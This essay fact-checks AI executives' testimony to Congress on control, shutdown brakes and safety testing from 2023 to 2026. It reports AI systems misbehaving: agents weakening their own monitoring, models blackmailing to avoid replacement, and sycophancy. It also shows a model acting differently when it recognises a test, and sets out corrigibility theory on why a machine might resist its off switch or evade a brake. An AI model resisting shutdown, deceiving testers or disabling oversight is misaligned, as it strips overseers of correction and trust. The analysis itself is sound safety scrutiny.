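Anthropic still trains Claude with a constitution. In 2023 the document was a list of short instructions for choosing between two answers, but now it explains how Claude should act and why.

Some evidence suggests that teaching a model the reasons works better than drilling it on examples. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution also helped, as did training on stories in which AIs behave well. When the researchers instead trained a model on cases resembling the test, it did better on the test but no better in separate audits.

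That last result is also a reason not to assume that the good scores in the 2022 paper would carry over to unfamiliar situations.

Other work at Anthropic was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that certain kinds of training can carry over widely, because Lindsey was describing what often happens in practice. Amodei had told Blumenthal that Anthropic could not assume Claude would follow a principle just because it had been trained on one, and this was still true more than three years after the hearing.

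## IBM and Microsoft on keeping AI under human control

Some executives claimed more broadly that people control AI or could be sure of controlling it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the May 2023 hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery said that AI systems "are within our control today, as are the solutions". Altman called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature" and said people had "a great deal of control" over it. In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed "safety brakes" for AI that runs critical infrastructure, such as power grids. In his prepared statement, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), he wrote that laws requiring such brakes would ensure that these systems "remain under human control at all times".

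These claims are hard to check because "control" can mean at least three things:

- A user can steer the output, for example by asking for a shorter answer and getting one.
- A developer can predict how the system will behave, including in situations that nobody has tested.
- An operator can stop the system.

A system can be under control in one sense but not in the others. For example, an operator can shut down a program that nobody understands, and a user can steer a chatbot into behaviour its developer never expected.

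| Statement | What it needs in order to be true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: people have "a great deal of control over" GPT-4 "in how they use it" | Users can steer the output | Supported |
| Montgomery: AI systems "are within our control today" | Developers can predict behaviour, and operators can stop the systems | Overstated |
| Smith: brakes would keep AI "under human control at all times" | Operators can always stop the systems, and know when to | Overstated |

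### Altman's "a tool, not a creature"

When Blumenthal asked about jobs, Altman said it was easy to confuse a tool with a creature, and that people had a great deal of control over GPT-4 "in how they use it". The quoted phrase limits his claim to what users can do.

Altman's claim of "a great deal of control" is **supported**. Users could rephrase a request, ask for changes or throw the answer away. They could steer GPT-4's subject and style more reliably than its accuracy, as Klobuchar found when ChatGPT made up an address for a polling place. Altman did not claim complete control, and he told Blumenthal that the technology still made mistakes.

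However, giving users more control may leave the developer with less. Jailbreaks that got past GPT-4's refusal training worked because users could steer the model so well. Altman's sentence therefore gave senators no reason to think OpenAI could predict what GPT-4 would do.

The word "tool" also suggests something that does nothing until a person uses it. That was roughly true of ChatGPT in May 2023, which answered a message and then waited for the next one. It was less true of Auto-GPT, the software Marcus said frightened him, because a user could give it a goal and let it choose the steps.

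People who called AI a tool disagreed about how much regulation it needed. Graham took up the word and compared AI to a ladder, which has to meet standards and whose maker can be sued if it fails. He wanted an agency that could license AI developers and revoke their licences, and Altman agreed. Montgomery also called AI "just a tool", but she concluded that Congress should regulate its uses rather than the technology itself.

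### Montgomery's "within our control today"

In her prepared statement, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), Montgomery uses the sentence about control to argue against "a six-month pause". When she spoke, she did not mention the pause and said that "we don't have to slam the brakes on innovation, either".

Hawley later asked Altman about this pause. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had published the open letter proposing it in March. The letter warned that developers were racing to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". To answer that warning, Montgomery's sentence has to mean that developers can predict what their systems will do. A claim that developers can stop their systems would not answer it, because the letter was asking them to pause.

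The evidence on prediction was mixed. In its GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI wrote that it had accurately forecast the model's final score at predicting text, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It had also forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems. But it found some abilities hard to predict, such as performance on a task where models had been getting worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The forecasts also covered only average performance, so they could not show how the model would respond to a particular unusual request.

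Marcus, who spoke straight after Montgomery, told the senators that AI systems were "powerful, reckless, and difficult to control" and that even their makers did not entirely understand how they worked.

The evidence that operators could stop AI systems was better. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. IBM had also exercised control over its products by ending sales of general-purpose facial recognition, and Montgomery said its AI Ethics Board played a central part in that decision.

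But no company can recall a model that people have downloaded. By the time of the hearing, copies of Meta's language model LLaMA had been circulating online without the company's permission for about two months. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker NVIDIA, told the subcommittee in September that even very large models would fit on a large USB drive.

Montgomery may have meant only that people can still decide which rules AI should follow, as the words "as are the solutions" suggest. Her sentence would then be true, but it would have little bearing on whether the systems behave as intended.

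Her claim is **overstated**, and she cited no source for it. She described how IBM governs its own AI, with an ethics board that reviews uses of the technology and factsheets that explain how a model works. These practices are sensible, but they are not evidence that other companies' systems are under control. She also wanted companies that deploy high-risk systems to keep monitoring and retesting them, which would be less necessary if developers could predict what the systems would do.

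Montgomery compared AI to a wrench, which can help build a desk or an airplane, and pointed out that the rules for those products depend on their use. The comparison is a reasonable argument for stricter rules where the risks are greater, but a poor argument about control, because a wrench has no behaviour of its own to predict.

No senator questioned the claim about control, either in person or in writing. Hirono came closest when she told Montgomery that the same AI could write a joke or help with election fraud, so looking only at its use would not be enough. But she was questioning IBM's approach to regulation. *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023) contains Montgomery's answers to Durbin and Blumenthal on children's mental health, regulation, legal liability and payment for training data.

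### What Smith said safety brakes would do

Smith's proposal was more specific. He compared safety brakes to the device that catches an elevator if its cable fails and the emergency brakes on school buses. He wrote that brakes would vary between systems, but that all of them should be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and to "disengage or deactivate the AI system" if it behaved in an unintended way.

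Smith proposed a law with four parts:

1. Regulators would decide which systems need brakes. They could start with highly capable systems that affect large networks, direct physical equipment, run at least partly on their own and could cause large-scale harm if they failed.
2. Developers would build brakes into the design of those systems.
3. The companies using the systems would test them regularly and have to prove that they could operate the brakes.
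4. The systems would run only in licensed data centres, where the operator could step in if the first brake failed.

Four months earlier, Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) had proposed that operators of these systems, rather than developers, should build the brakes. This matters because an electricity company knows how its grid can fail, but an AI developer knows more about how its model can fail, and a good brake would probably need both kinds of knowledge.

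At the hearing, Smith gave a shorter version. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he named the electrical grid, self-driving cars and the water supply as things that would need a brake. He compared the brake to the circuit breaker in every home, which can "stop the flow of electricity if that's needed". He later told Ossoff that safety systems should be in the model, the application or the data centre, or in all three.

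Smith praised Blumenthal and Hawley for including safety brakes in the legislative framework they had just published. But the senators used the term mainly to mean notifying people when AI makes decisions about them and giving them a right to human review. Those measures might help someone whose loan application an AI had rejected, but they would not disconnect an AI from a power grid. At the hearing, nobody mentioned the difference, and no senator asked how a brake would work.

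Smith was careful about the present, writing that relatively few AI systems yet had the kind of control over infrastructure that would require a brake. He did not say that Microsoft had already built one. His recommendation was sound, since a backup is useful even if it sometimes fails. But his prediction that brakes would keep these systems under human control "at all times" is **overstated**, for two reasons.

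One difficulty is that a brake has to detect the problem. A circuit breaker measures the current and trips when it gets too high, but no instrument measures "unintended behavior", so engineers have to decide in advance which signs of trouble the brake should detect.

Smith's answers about Microsoft's Bing chatbot show how hard it is to keep AI under human control. He told Hawley that Bing had a "safety architecture", including a program that recognises dangerous requests and instructions that stop the chatbot from answering them. Hawley replied that this had not stopped the chatbot from urging a reporter to leave his wife. Smith said that Microsoft "didn't envision that use" and had fixed the problem the next day. So Microsoft could change the system quickly but had not predicted how it would behave. A day's delay is tolerable for a chatbot but not for a power grid. Smith also said that the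 same thing "will not happen" if the reporter tries again, but he cited no test, so this claim cannot be checked.

The other reason is that stopping a system is not always safe. A stopped elevator can wait for help, but a power grid has to balance supply and demand every second. If a brake disconnects the AI, other software or trained staff must take over at once. Smith's rule that companies prove they can operate their brakes would help, provided the tests included running the grid without the AI.

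### Why a machine might resist its off switch

A sufficiently capable AI system might interfere with its brake, which an elevator cannot do. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong examined this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They called a machine corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down.

They argued that machines would not be corrigible by default. A machine that has been switched off cannot achieve its goal, whatever the goal is. If it chooses actions by how well they serve that goal, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

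Rewarding the machine for shutting down does not solve the problem. Suppose it gets 10 points for finishing its task. It does better by blocking the switch if shutdown earns 5 points, and by provoking someone into pressing the switch if shutdown earns 15.

Soares and his colleagues also considered making the two rewards equal, so that the machine gains nothing by influencing the decision. But then the machine has no reason to keep the switch working, or to include one in any new program it writes. They concluded that none of the proposals they studied met all their requirements.

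A year later, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell suggested a different approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). (Russell, a computer scientist, testified beside Amodei in July 2023.) They considered a machine built to do what people want but uncertain what that is. If a person reaches for the off switch, the machine can treat this as evidence that it was about to do something wrong.

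For example, suppose a machine that runs a city's water supply has produced a new pumping plan. The plan is worth +10 to the residents if it suits them and −10 if it does not, and switching the machine off is worth 0. The machine estimates a 60% chance that the plan suits the residents.

If the machine disables its switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it leaves the switch alone, an operator who knows what the residents want will allow a good plan and stop a bad one. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the machine does better by leaving the switch alone.

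But real operators make mistakes. Suppose this one makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, stopping some good plans and allowing some bad ones. The table compares the machine's options when it is unsure about the plan and when it is almost certain.

| Machine's belief that the plan is good | Disable the switch and go ahead | Accept the switch, operator never wrong | Accept the switch, operator wrong 10% of the time |
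|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

The unsure machine accepts the switch even when the operator is fallible. The machine that is 99% certain its plan is good does better by disabling the switch because, by its estimate, the operator will stop more good plans than bad ones. The operator in this example is right 90% of the time, so disabling the switch becomes the better choice once the machine's confidence passes 90%.

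More generally, let *U* be the unknown value of the plan and E the average over everything the machine thinks possible. If the operator is never wrong, the benefit of accepting the off switch is E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0). This is never negative, but it is zero when the machine is certain of *U*. A machine with good aims could therefore still resist being switched off if it was too confident that it knew what people wanted.

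Ryan Carey found a weakness in this approach. His *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) showed that a machine unsure of people's goals may still ignore a shutdown command if its programmers made a mistake in describing what those goals might be. Research on other approaches gave some grounds for optimism. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong proved in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that some methods of training by trial and error do not teach a machine to avoid interruptions, and that at least one other method can be adjusted to prevent this.

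These results all concern idealised machines that choose actions to maximise a score. GPT-4 was not obviously such a machine, and nobody had shown by 2023 that it would resist being switched off. The theory therefore does not contradict Montgomery, who was talking about "today", or Smith, who was proposing a safeguard. But it gives a reason to doubt that stopping an AI system will stay as easy as it was in 2023. Neither witness mentioned this research, although Microsoft had acknowledged that "thoughtful individuals" were asking whether people could control AI as it became more powerful.

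### A brake outside the model

An engineer could reply that a brake on a power grid does not need the AI's cooperation. A separate device between the AI and the grid's equipment could use its own sensors to disconnect the AI if the frequency of the current moved too far from the normal 60 hertz. It would work the same way whatever the AI was trying to do. Smith's proposal for data centres relies on the same idea, since an operator can cut off the computers the AI runs on.

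Dally made a similar argument at the September hearing. He said that an AI system can cause harm only if someone connects its output to something harmful, and that a person should stand between the two when the danger is serious. He called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities) "science fiction". Blumenthal answered that "science fiction has a way of coming true".

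The engineer's reply is good for a system with a few known connections to physical equipment, but it depends on the AI being unable to interfere with the brake. An AI that could change the brake's settings, or supply the readings it uses, might be able to disable it. A human operator is also a weaker safeguard if the AI provides most of the information on the operator's screen, or makes more recommendations than anyone has time to check.

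Even a fully separate brake protects only against dangers that engineers have thought to measure. A brake that monitored only frequency, for example, would not trigger if an AI kept the grid at 60 hertz while using up the spare capacity needed for the next storm.

Smith wrote that developers should build brakes "into the design" of AI systems, but he did not specify whether these would be separate equipment or part of the AI's own software. The arguments about corrigibility apply much more strongly to a brake inside the software. Smith did say that the details needed more work, and his second brake, in the data centre, would be outside the application.

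### Monitoring and shutdown in 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its AI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI thought the agents might have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but it had no satisfactory explanation.

An agent that does not value its own survival may still interfere with a safeguard if it can alter the safeguard and misreads what it has permission to do. A brake that the agent cannot alter would not depend on how the agent interprets its instructions.

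In September 2026, a month before OpenAI's disclosure, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for AI models that puts human control ahead of capability, independence and task completion. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that the draft requires models to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task if the only alternative is to get around the rules.

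These requirements are close to what Soares and his colleagues meant by corrigibility. They differ from the brakes Smith proposed in 2023 because they depend on training a model to behave a certain way. At publication, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. It planned to revise the draft before using it to guide development from 2027. Until then, nobody can test whether a model trained on the code would accept being shut down halfway through a task.

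## OpenAI's 2025 Senate testimony and the time it spent on safety testing

In May 2023, Altman cited the more than six months OpenAI had spent on GPT-4 as evidence of its care. When he testified to the Senate again on 8 May 2025, before the Commerce Committee, he did not say how long OpenAI had tested any model, and no senator asked. By then, newspapers had reported that OpenAI was testing some new models in a week or less. The company had also just withdrawn a ChatGPT update because of a fault its tests had missed.

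### What the senators asked

Altman appeared with Microsoft's Brad Smith and the heads of AMD, which designs chips, and CoreWeave, which runs data centres for AI. Axios (2025) reported that all four pressed for minimal regulation and maximum government support. Twenty-two senators questioned them for just over three hours, mostly about electricity, chips, exports and competition with China.

The table lists the main exchanges in which Altman or Smith discussed testing, standards or limits on AI. The exchanges come from the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency.

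| Senator | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hickenlooper | How does Microsoft evaluate its Copilot assistant before release, and who reviews it independently? | Smith: two safety boards, engineering tools and red teams |
| Hickenlooper | Could voluntary independent evaluations help validate OpenAI's own tests? | Altman: yes, outside testers are "a critical part" of the process |
| Klobuchar | What standards or metrics does OpenAI use to check that outputs are correct? | Altman: false statements are becoming much rarer |
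| Rosen | Would OpenAI help create a standard test for antisemitism? | Altman: it already works with civil society on the subject |
| Markey | Can algorithms be biased? | Smith: yes, "which is why we test"; Altman: "Of course" |
| Moreno | How can companies protect children? | Altman: with tighter rules, though OpenAI cannot be sure who is a child |
| Cantwell | Does the country need NIST to set standards? | Altman: no, but "it can be helpful"; Smith: yes |
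| Cruz | How harmful would a heavy-handed system of prior approval be? | Altman: "disastrous"; Smith agreed |
| Schatz | Is self-regulation sufficient? | Altman: no, "some policy is good" |

Only John Hickenlooper asked how a company evaluates a product before releasing it. He asked Smith and Altman one question each, and neither question was about how long the testing takes. The full text of the hearing in Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) contains no mention of the withdrawn update or the press reports.

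Hickenlooper asked which teams independent of Microsoft's product developers had reviewed Copilot. Smith named the Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft shares with OpenAI, a second board inside Microsoft, and red teams that attack the product's features. He did not name anyone outside the two companies. He said a product is released once the tests are complete and "the results are satisfactory", but did not say what would make them unsatisfactory. On the evidence available in 2026, Smith's account is **true but incomplete**, because Microsoft had given users in India an early version of GPT-4 without the joint board's approval.

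Klobuchar's question about metrics followed a New York Times report that hallucinations were getting worse. Altman said that "on the whole" they were "getting much better", but named no metric. He was probably right if the comparison is with the first version of ChatGPT. But OpenAI's system card for o3, a model it had released three weeks earlier, reported that o3 hallucinated on 33% of a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, so it got more right as well as more wrong. Altman's answer is **true but incomplete**.

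Senator Edward Markey asked in writing what OpenAI was doing about hallucinations. Altman replied that the company has usage policies "designed to protect against potential harms", but a usage policy cannot stop a model from making a false statement.

### Altman's written claims about testing

The prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), has one sentence on testing. After warning that more capable AI will create new risks, Altman wrote, "That's why we red-team relentlessly and lead the industry in transparency."

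The first half is overstated. Six days earlier, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) had said that the company conducts red teaming for frontier models and for those that introduce "risky new product surfaces". An ordinary update to ChatGPT, which had more than 500 million weekly users, might therefore get no red teaming.

The second half cannot be checked because Altman named no measure of transparency, and the evidence is mixed. In April OpenAI had released its GPT-4.1 model without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, but the company's account of the withdrawn update was detailed and unflattering.

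After the hearing, nine senators sent Altman 49 written questions, not counting follow-up parts. Only Brian Schatz's tenth question was directly about testing OpenAI's models before release. He asked whether Altman agreed that one of the board's core responsibilities was to make sure the company tested them thoroughly. Altman replied that OpenAI conducts "extensive safety testing" and that a board committee "exercises oversight over major model releases", but he did not answer yes or no.

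Schatz also asked whether OpenAI still maintained the voluntary commitments it had made to the Biden administration, which included internal and external testing before release. Altman answered that OpenAI "continues to prioritize" safe development. When Schatz asked about the voluntary promises AI companies had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, Altman wrote that OpenAI "remains committed to fulfilling" them. Since he was evidently able to give a plain answer about the Seoul promises, his vague answer about the Biden-era commitments leaves their status in doubt.

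Smith was more forthcoming about the state of the science. He told Maria Cantwell in writing that there was "a dearth of consensus reference points" for identifying the most likely risks and evaluating them reliably. He suggested that NIST could develop ways of "evaluating evaluations", to establish whether a test is scientifically valid. His account is **supported** by the trouble OpenAI had just had with its own tests.

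### From licences to a light touch

Altman's views on regulation had changed a good deal since 2023.

| Subject | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission | An agency should license powerful models and be able to revoke the licence | Heavy-handed prior approval would be "disastrous" |
| Safety standards | A model should have to pass specific tests before release | Industry should work out standards first, and government can adopt them later |
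| Outside testing | The law should require independent audits | Outside testing is valuable, and a voluntary partnership with government is "a good model" |

Some accounts exaggerate the change. In the introduction to the transcript, Lima-Strong described Altman as rejecting any requirement that developers vet their systems before release, but Ted Cruz had asked him about government approval. In the newsletter post *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi accused Altman of "opposing all meaningful regulation". But Altman told Schatz that self-regulation was not enough, and told Klobuchar that rules based on the level of risk made sense.

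Cruz's question was also leading, since few people would defend a process described as heavy-handed. But a licence that an agency can refuse is a form of prior approval, and Altman had proposed such a licence in 2023. Schatz said he did not think anybody, even on the Democratic side, was proposing European-style approval. No senator reminded Altman of his earlier proposal.

Altman told Schatz that, having "learned more about how the world works", he was more afraid of regulation going too far. His answer to Cruz was about the data, computing power and research that companies need to build models, but a safety test before release would not take these away. He gave Senator Eric Schmitt a more relevant reason, saying that European rules require a long process before a model's release, so users there wait months for products that are "quite safe and robust".

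Such a delay is a real drawback if the products are safe, but a regulator would need the test results to know whether they are. In 2023, Altman had presented a long wait as a strength. His two positions are compatible, because a company that chooses to wait also chooses when to stop waiting, but he valued delay very differently in each.

Smith agreed with Altman that requiring prior approval would slow innovation. But in his last answer before Cruz closed the hearing, Smith said that the federal government should lead on "product safety and pre-release reviews". He did not explain how a review would differ from an approval.

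### Reports of shorter testing

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for severe risks into one week before the launch that May. The company had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the newspaper that a week had been enough, but acknowledged the schedule was tight. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

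The week was only part of the testing. According to the GPT-4o system card, outside red teamers began testing early versions of the model in early March, about ten weeks before the launch. A fair comparison with GPT-4's six months would use those ten weeks, because the six months also included red teaming and retraining.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days for evaluations that had once taken months. Some people testing o3 had less than a week. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had discovered some of the model's dangerous abilities only after two months. Others worried that they were testing earlier versions of models rather than the ones OpenAI released.

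METR, an outside evaluator, made a similar complaint on the record a few days later. METR grew out of the team that had tested GPT-4 at the Alignment Research Center, and it had access to an early version of o3 for about three weeks before the model's release. It wrote that it had tested the model in a "relatively short time" with only simple software around it, and that more effort would probably have shown higher performance. Three weeks is longer than the days the newspaper reported, so access seems to have varied between groups.

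All of this was public when Altman told Hickenlooper that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process. His statement was true but incomplete. Outsiders tested the models and found faults, but a senator interested in independent evaluation also needed to know that one evaluator had just said it was short of time. Altman conceded that the company had "not been perfect". He also said its process led to models that the public "generally thinks are safe", but public opinion is weak evidence of safety because most users never see how a model responds to a dangerous request.

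### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, thirteen days before the hearing. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and, by the company's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

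The fault came from training. OpenAI rates a model's practice answers with several weighted reward signals, which measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example, an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6, and training pushes the model towards flattery. A signal that is useful in itself can therefore change which behaviour a model learns.

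OpenAI did not skip its usual checks.

| Check before release | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability, personality and usefulness | Results "generally looked good" |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Safety tests that can block a release | These mostly cover direct harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by the company's experts | Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |
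| Test for sycophancy | The release process did not include one |

The company therefore had to choose between good results and the unease of some of its experts. It went with the results, mainly because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured what users liked, which the training had also rewarded.

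OpenAI had already acknowledged the danger of sycophancy in its 2023 documentation for GPT-4, and it wrote after the rollback that staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the numbers looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. It admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle", and that it had given too little information in its release notes. But better tests would not remove the tendency towards sycophancy. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the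 problem was industry-wide and that fully solving it would require more substantial changes in how companies train models.

At the hearing, Altman told Senator Bernie Moreno, without being asked about it, that people were relying on AI for life advice and emotional support, and that "we have to, like, understand it and watch it very carefully". His remark is **true but incomplete**, because OpenAI had written six days earlier that the withdrawn update raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, and Altman did not mention this.

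### What would make a short testing period adequate

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests, and that it balanced speed with thoroughness. The argument is reasonable, because a computer can put thousands of prompts to a model overnight, so the number of days is a poor measure of how much testing was done.

Suppose a team has a 2% chance each day of finding a certain fault. Its chance of finding the fault is 13% over a week and 97% over six months. If automation lets the team do ten times as much probing each day, its chance over a week rises to about 76%. In this example, automation makes up for much, but not all, of the lost time.

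The example holds only if the automated tests cover the right kind of fault. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so running the existing tests ten times as often would have done little to expose it. Outsiders would need to know which dangers the tests covered or left out, and how much of the work was open-ended exploration by people, before they could judge whether a short testing period was long enough. Some of that exploration is hard to speed up, because a tester has to study one surprising answer before knowing what to try next.

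They would also need to know which version the company tested. OpenAI told the Financial Times that the versions it tested were essentially the same as those it released. That may be true, but each change in the April update had looked beneficial on its own, and the trouble seems to have come from combining them. A developer could settle the question by listing the tests it ran on the final version and repeating the most important ones after any further change.

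Outside testers need enough time to learn how a model behaves, build suitable tools and follow up on what they find. A company could publish the dates each group received access and let the group state, as METR did, whether it had finished. If testers were still finding serious faults in the last few days, the period was probably too short. A long stretch without new discoveries would be better evidence that the period was long enough, provided the testers had varied skills and were still trying new approaches.

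Safety testing protects people only if a bad result can delay the release. In April 2025, OpenAI's experts could report that something felt wrong, but others decided whether it mattered. OpenAI said in 2024 that the board committee Altman described to Schatz has the authority to delay a launch. Altman did not tell Schatz whether the committee had ever done so, or whether it would review a "subtle" update. A record of the launches OpenAI had postponed, with the reasons, would be more convincing than any number of days spent on testing.

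By these standards, the public evidence shows that OpenAI released the April update with a serious gap in test coverage, and that the people who noticed something wrong could not stop the release. It does not show that OpenAI tested o3 or GPT-4o too little overall.

### An allegation about GPT-4o and a review of Astra

In September 2025, Matthew Raine testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety testing. His 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The family had sued OpenAI in California in August, alleging that the company compressed months of planned testing into one week so that it could launch GPT-4o ahead of a competing product from Google.

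The figure of one week matches the Washington Post's report and may come from it, so the lawsuit can't be counted as a second, independent source. Whether more testing would have prevented Adam's death is a separate and harder question. When Raine testified, the case was three weeks old and no court had ruled on either point. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

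OpenAI has continued to favour voluntary review by governments. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Altman confirmed the Trump administration had reviewed the company's new model, Astra. He noted that the process was voluntary, adding "But we of course did it", and said that working closely with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improved. This is close to the arrangement he recommended to Cantwell in 2025. His remarks do not establish how long the reviewers had, whether they tested the final version, or whether OpenAI would have held Astra back if they had objected.

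## Anthropic's 2025 testimony and whether tests can detect dangerous behaviour

Government reviews like the one Altman described can stop a dangerous model only if the danger shows up in testing. Two Anthropic witnesses discussed such testing with House committees in 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder and head of policy, testified to the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June. Logan Graham testified to two Homeland Security subcommittees on 17 December. He runs Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for severe risks.

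Clark spoke about people misusing AI and about "accident risks", in which a model does something its makers did not intend. Graham spoke almost entirely about misuse. The table lists what each said Anthropic's methods could detect. Its sources are Clark's prepared statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), and the two hearing records, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) and the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

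| Subject | Clark, June 2025 | Graham, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Careful testing and controls can "mitigate" misuse, but some risks are "difficult to test for" | His team's job is "to build an early warning system" for advanced risks |
| Finding hidden behaviour | "Very hard", and would take a team about a month | No claim |
| Monitoring users | Needs better technology | Caught a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign within two weeks |
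| Interpretability | No claim | No claim |
| The blackmail experiment | An example of a risk that "we can manage" in the United States | Not mentioned |

Both men described Anthropic as building "interpretable" AI, but neither said that researchers could find dangerous behaviour by examining a model's internal computations. Their statements on that subject were less open to misunderstanding than Amodei's in 2023.

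### The blackmail experiment

Clark brought up the experiment himself. Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4, its most advanced model at the time, to act as an assistant at a fictional company. It gave the model emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. "In some scenarios", Clark told the committee, Claude threatened to reveal the affair to save itself. He added that models from every major AI company did similar things when tested, and that nobody had yet seen this behaviour in the real world.

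Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, gives the number that Clark left out. Claude attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement was more capable and shared its values. The testers had designed the scenario so that Claude's only options were to blackmail someone or accept being replaced. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the decision-makers. The 84% figure therefore does not estimate how often Claude would blackmail an ordinary user.

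Five days before the hearing, Anthropic published a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues put 16 models from several developers into similar situations. In the main blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Clark's statement about other companies' models is **supported**.

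His description of the experiment on Claude is **true but incomplete**. He volunteered one of his company's most embarrassing findings to a committee that was mainly interested in China, and he correctly called the situation extreme. But his phrase "in some scenarios" left out that blackmail was the usual result in the scenario he described. He later told Representative Nathaniel Moran that nobody would want a system that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" to design its own successor. A listener could have mistaken "very occasionally" for the rate of blackmail in the test.

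Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked about another scenario from the same study, in which a model could let an executive die to avoid being replaced. Clark answered that Anthropic puts its models in "edge-case scenarios" and that they sometimes take actions the company then has to study. Krishnamoorthi asked whether that meant yes, and Clark said it did.

### When a model recognises a test

A test shows what a model did during the test. A developer who uses the result to predict the model's behaviour in real use has to assume that the model doesn't act differently when tested. That assumption can be false if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

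Lynch and colleagues checked this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider, before it acted, whether it was in a test. The model attempted blackmail 55.1% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it concluded that it was in a test.

These figures show how a test could mislead its designers. Let *q* be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test. The rate of bad behaviour that the testers observe is then

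*q* × 6.5% + (1 − *q*) × 55.1%.

If the model recognises the test in 90% of runs, the testers observe a rate of about 11%. If it recognises the test in 99% of runs, they observe about 7%. In both cases, the rate would be 55% in an identical situation that the model took to be real. Running the test more often would make the testers' estimate more precise, but would not move it towards 55%.

The example assumes that the model's belief causes the difference, but the experiment did not prove this. The model might be more likely to call the situation real in runs where it was already heading towards blackmail. It could also mistake real use for a test.

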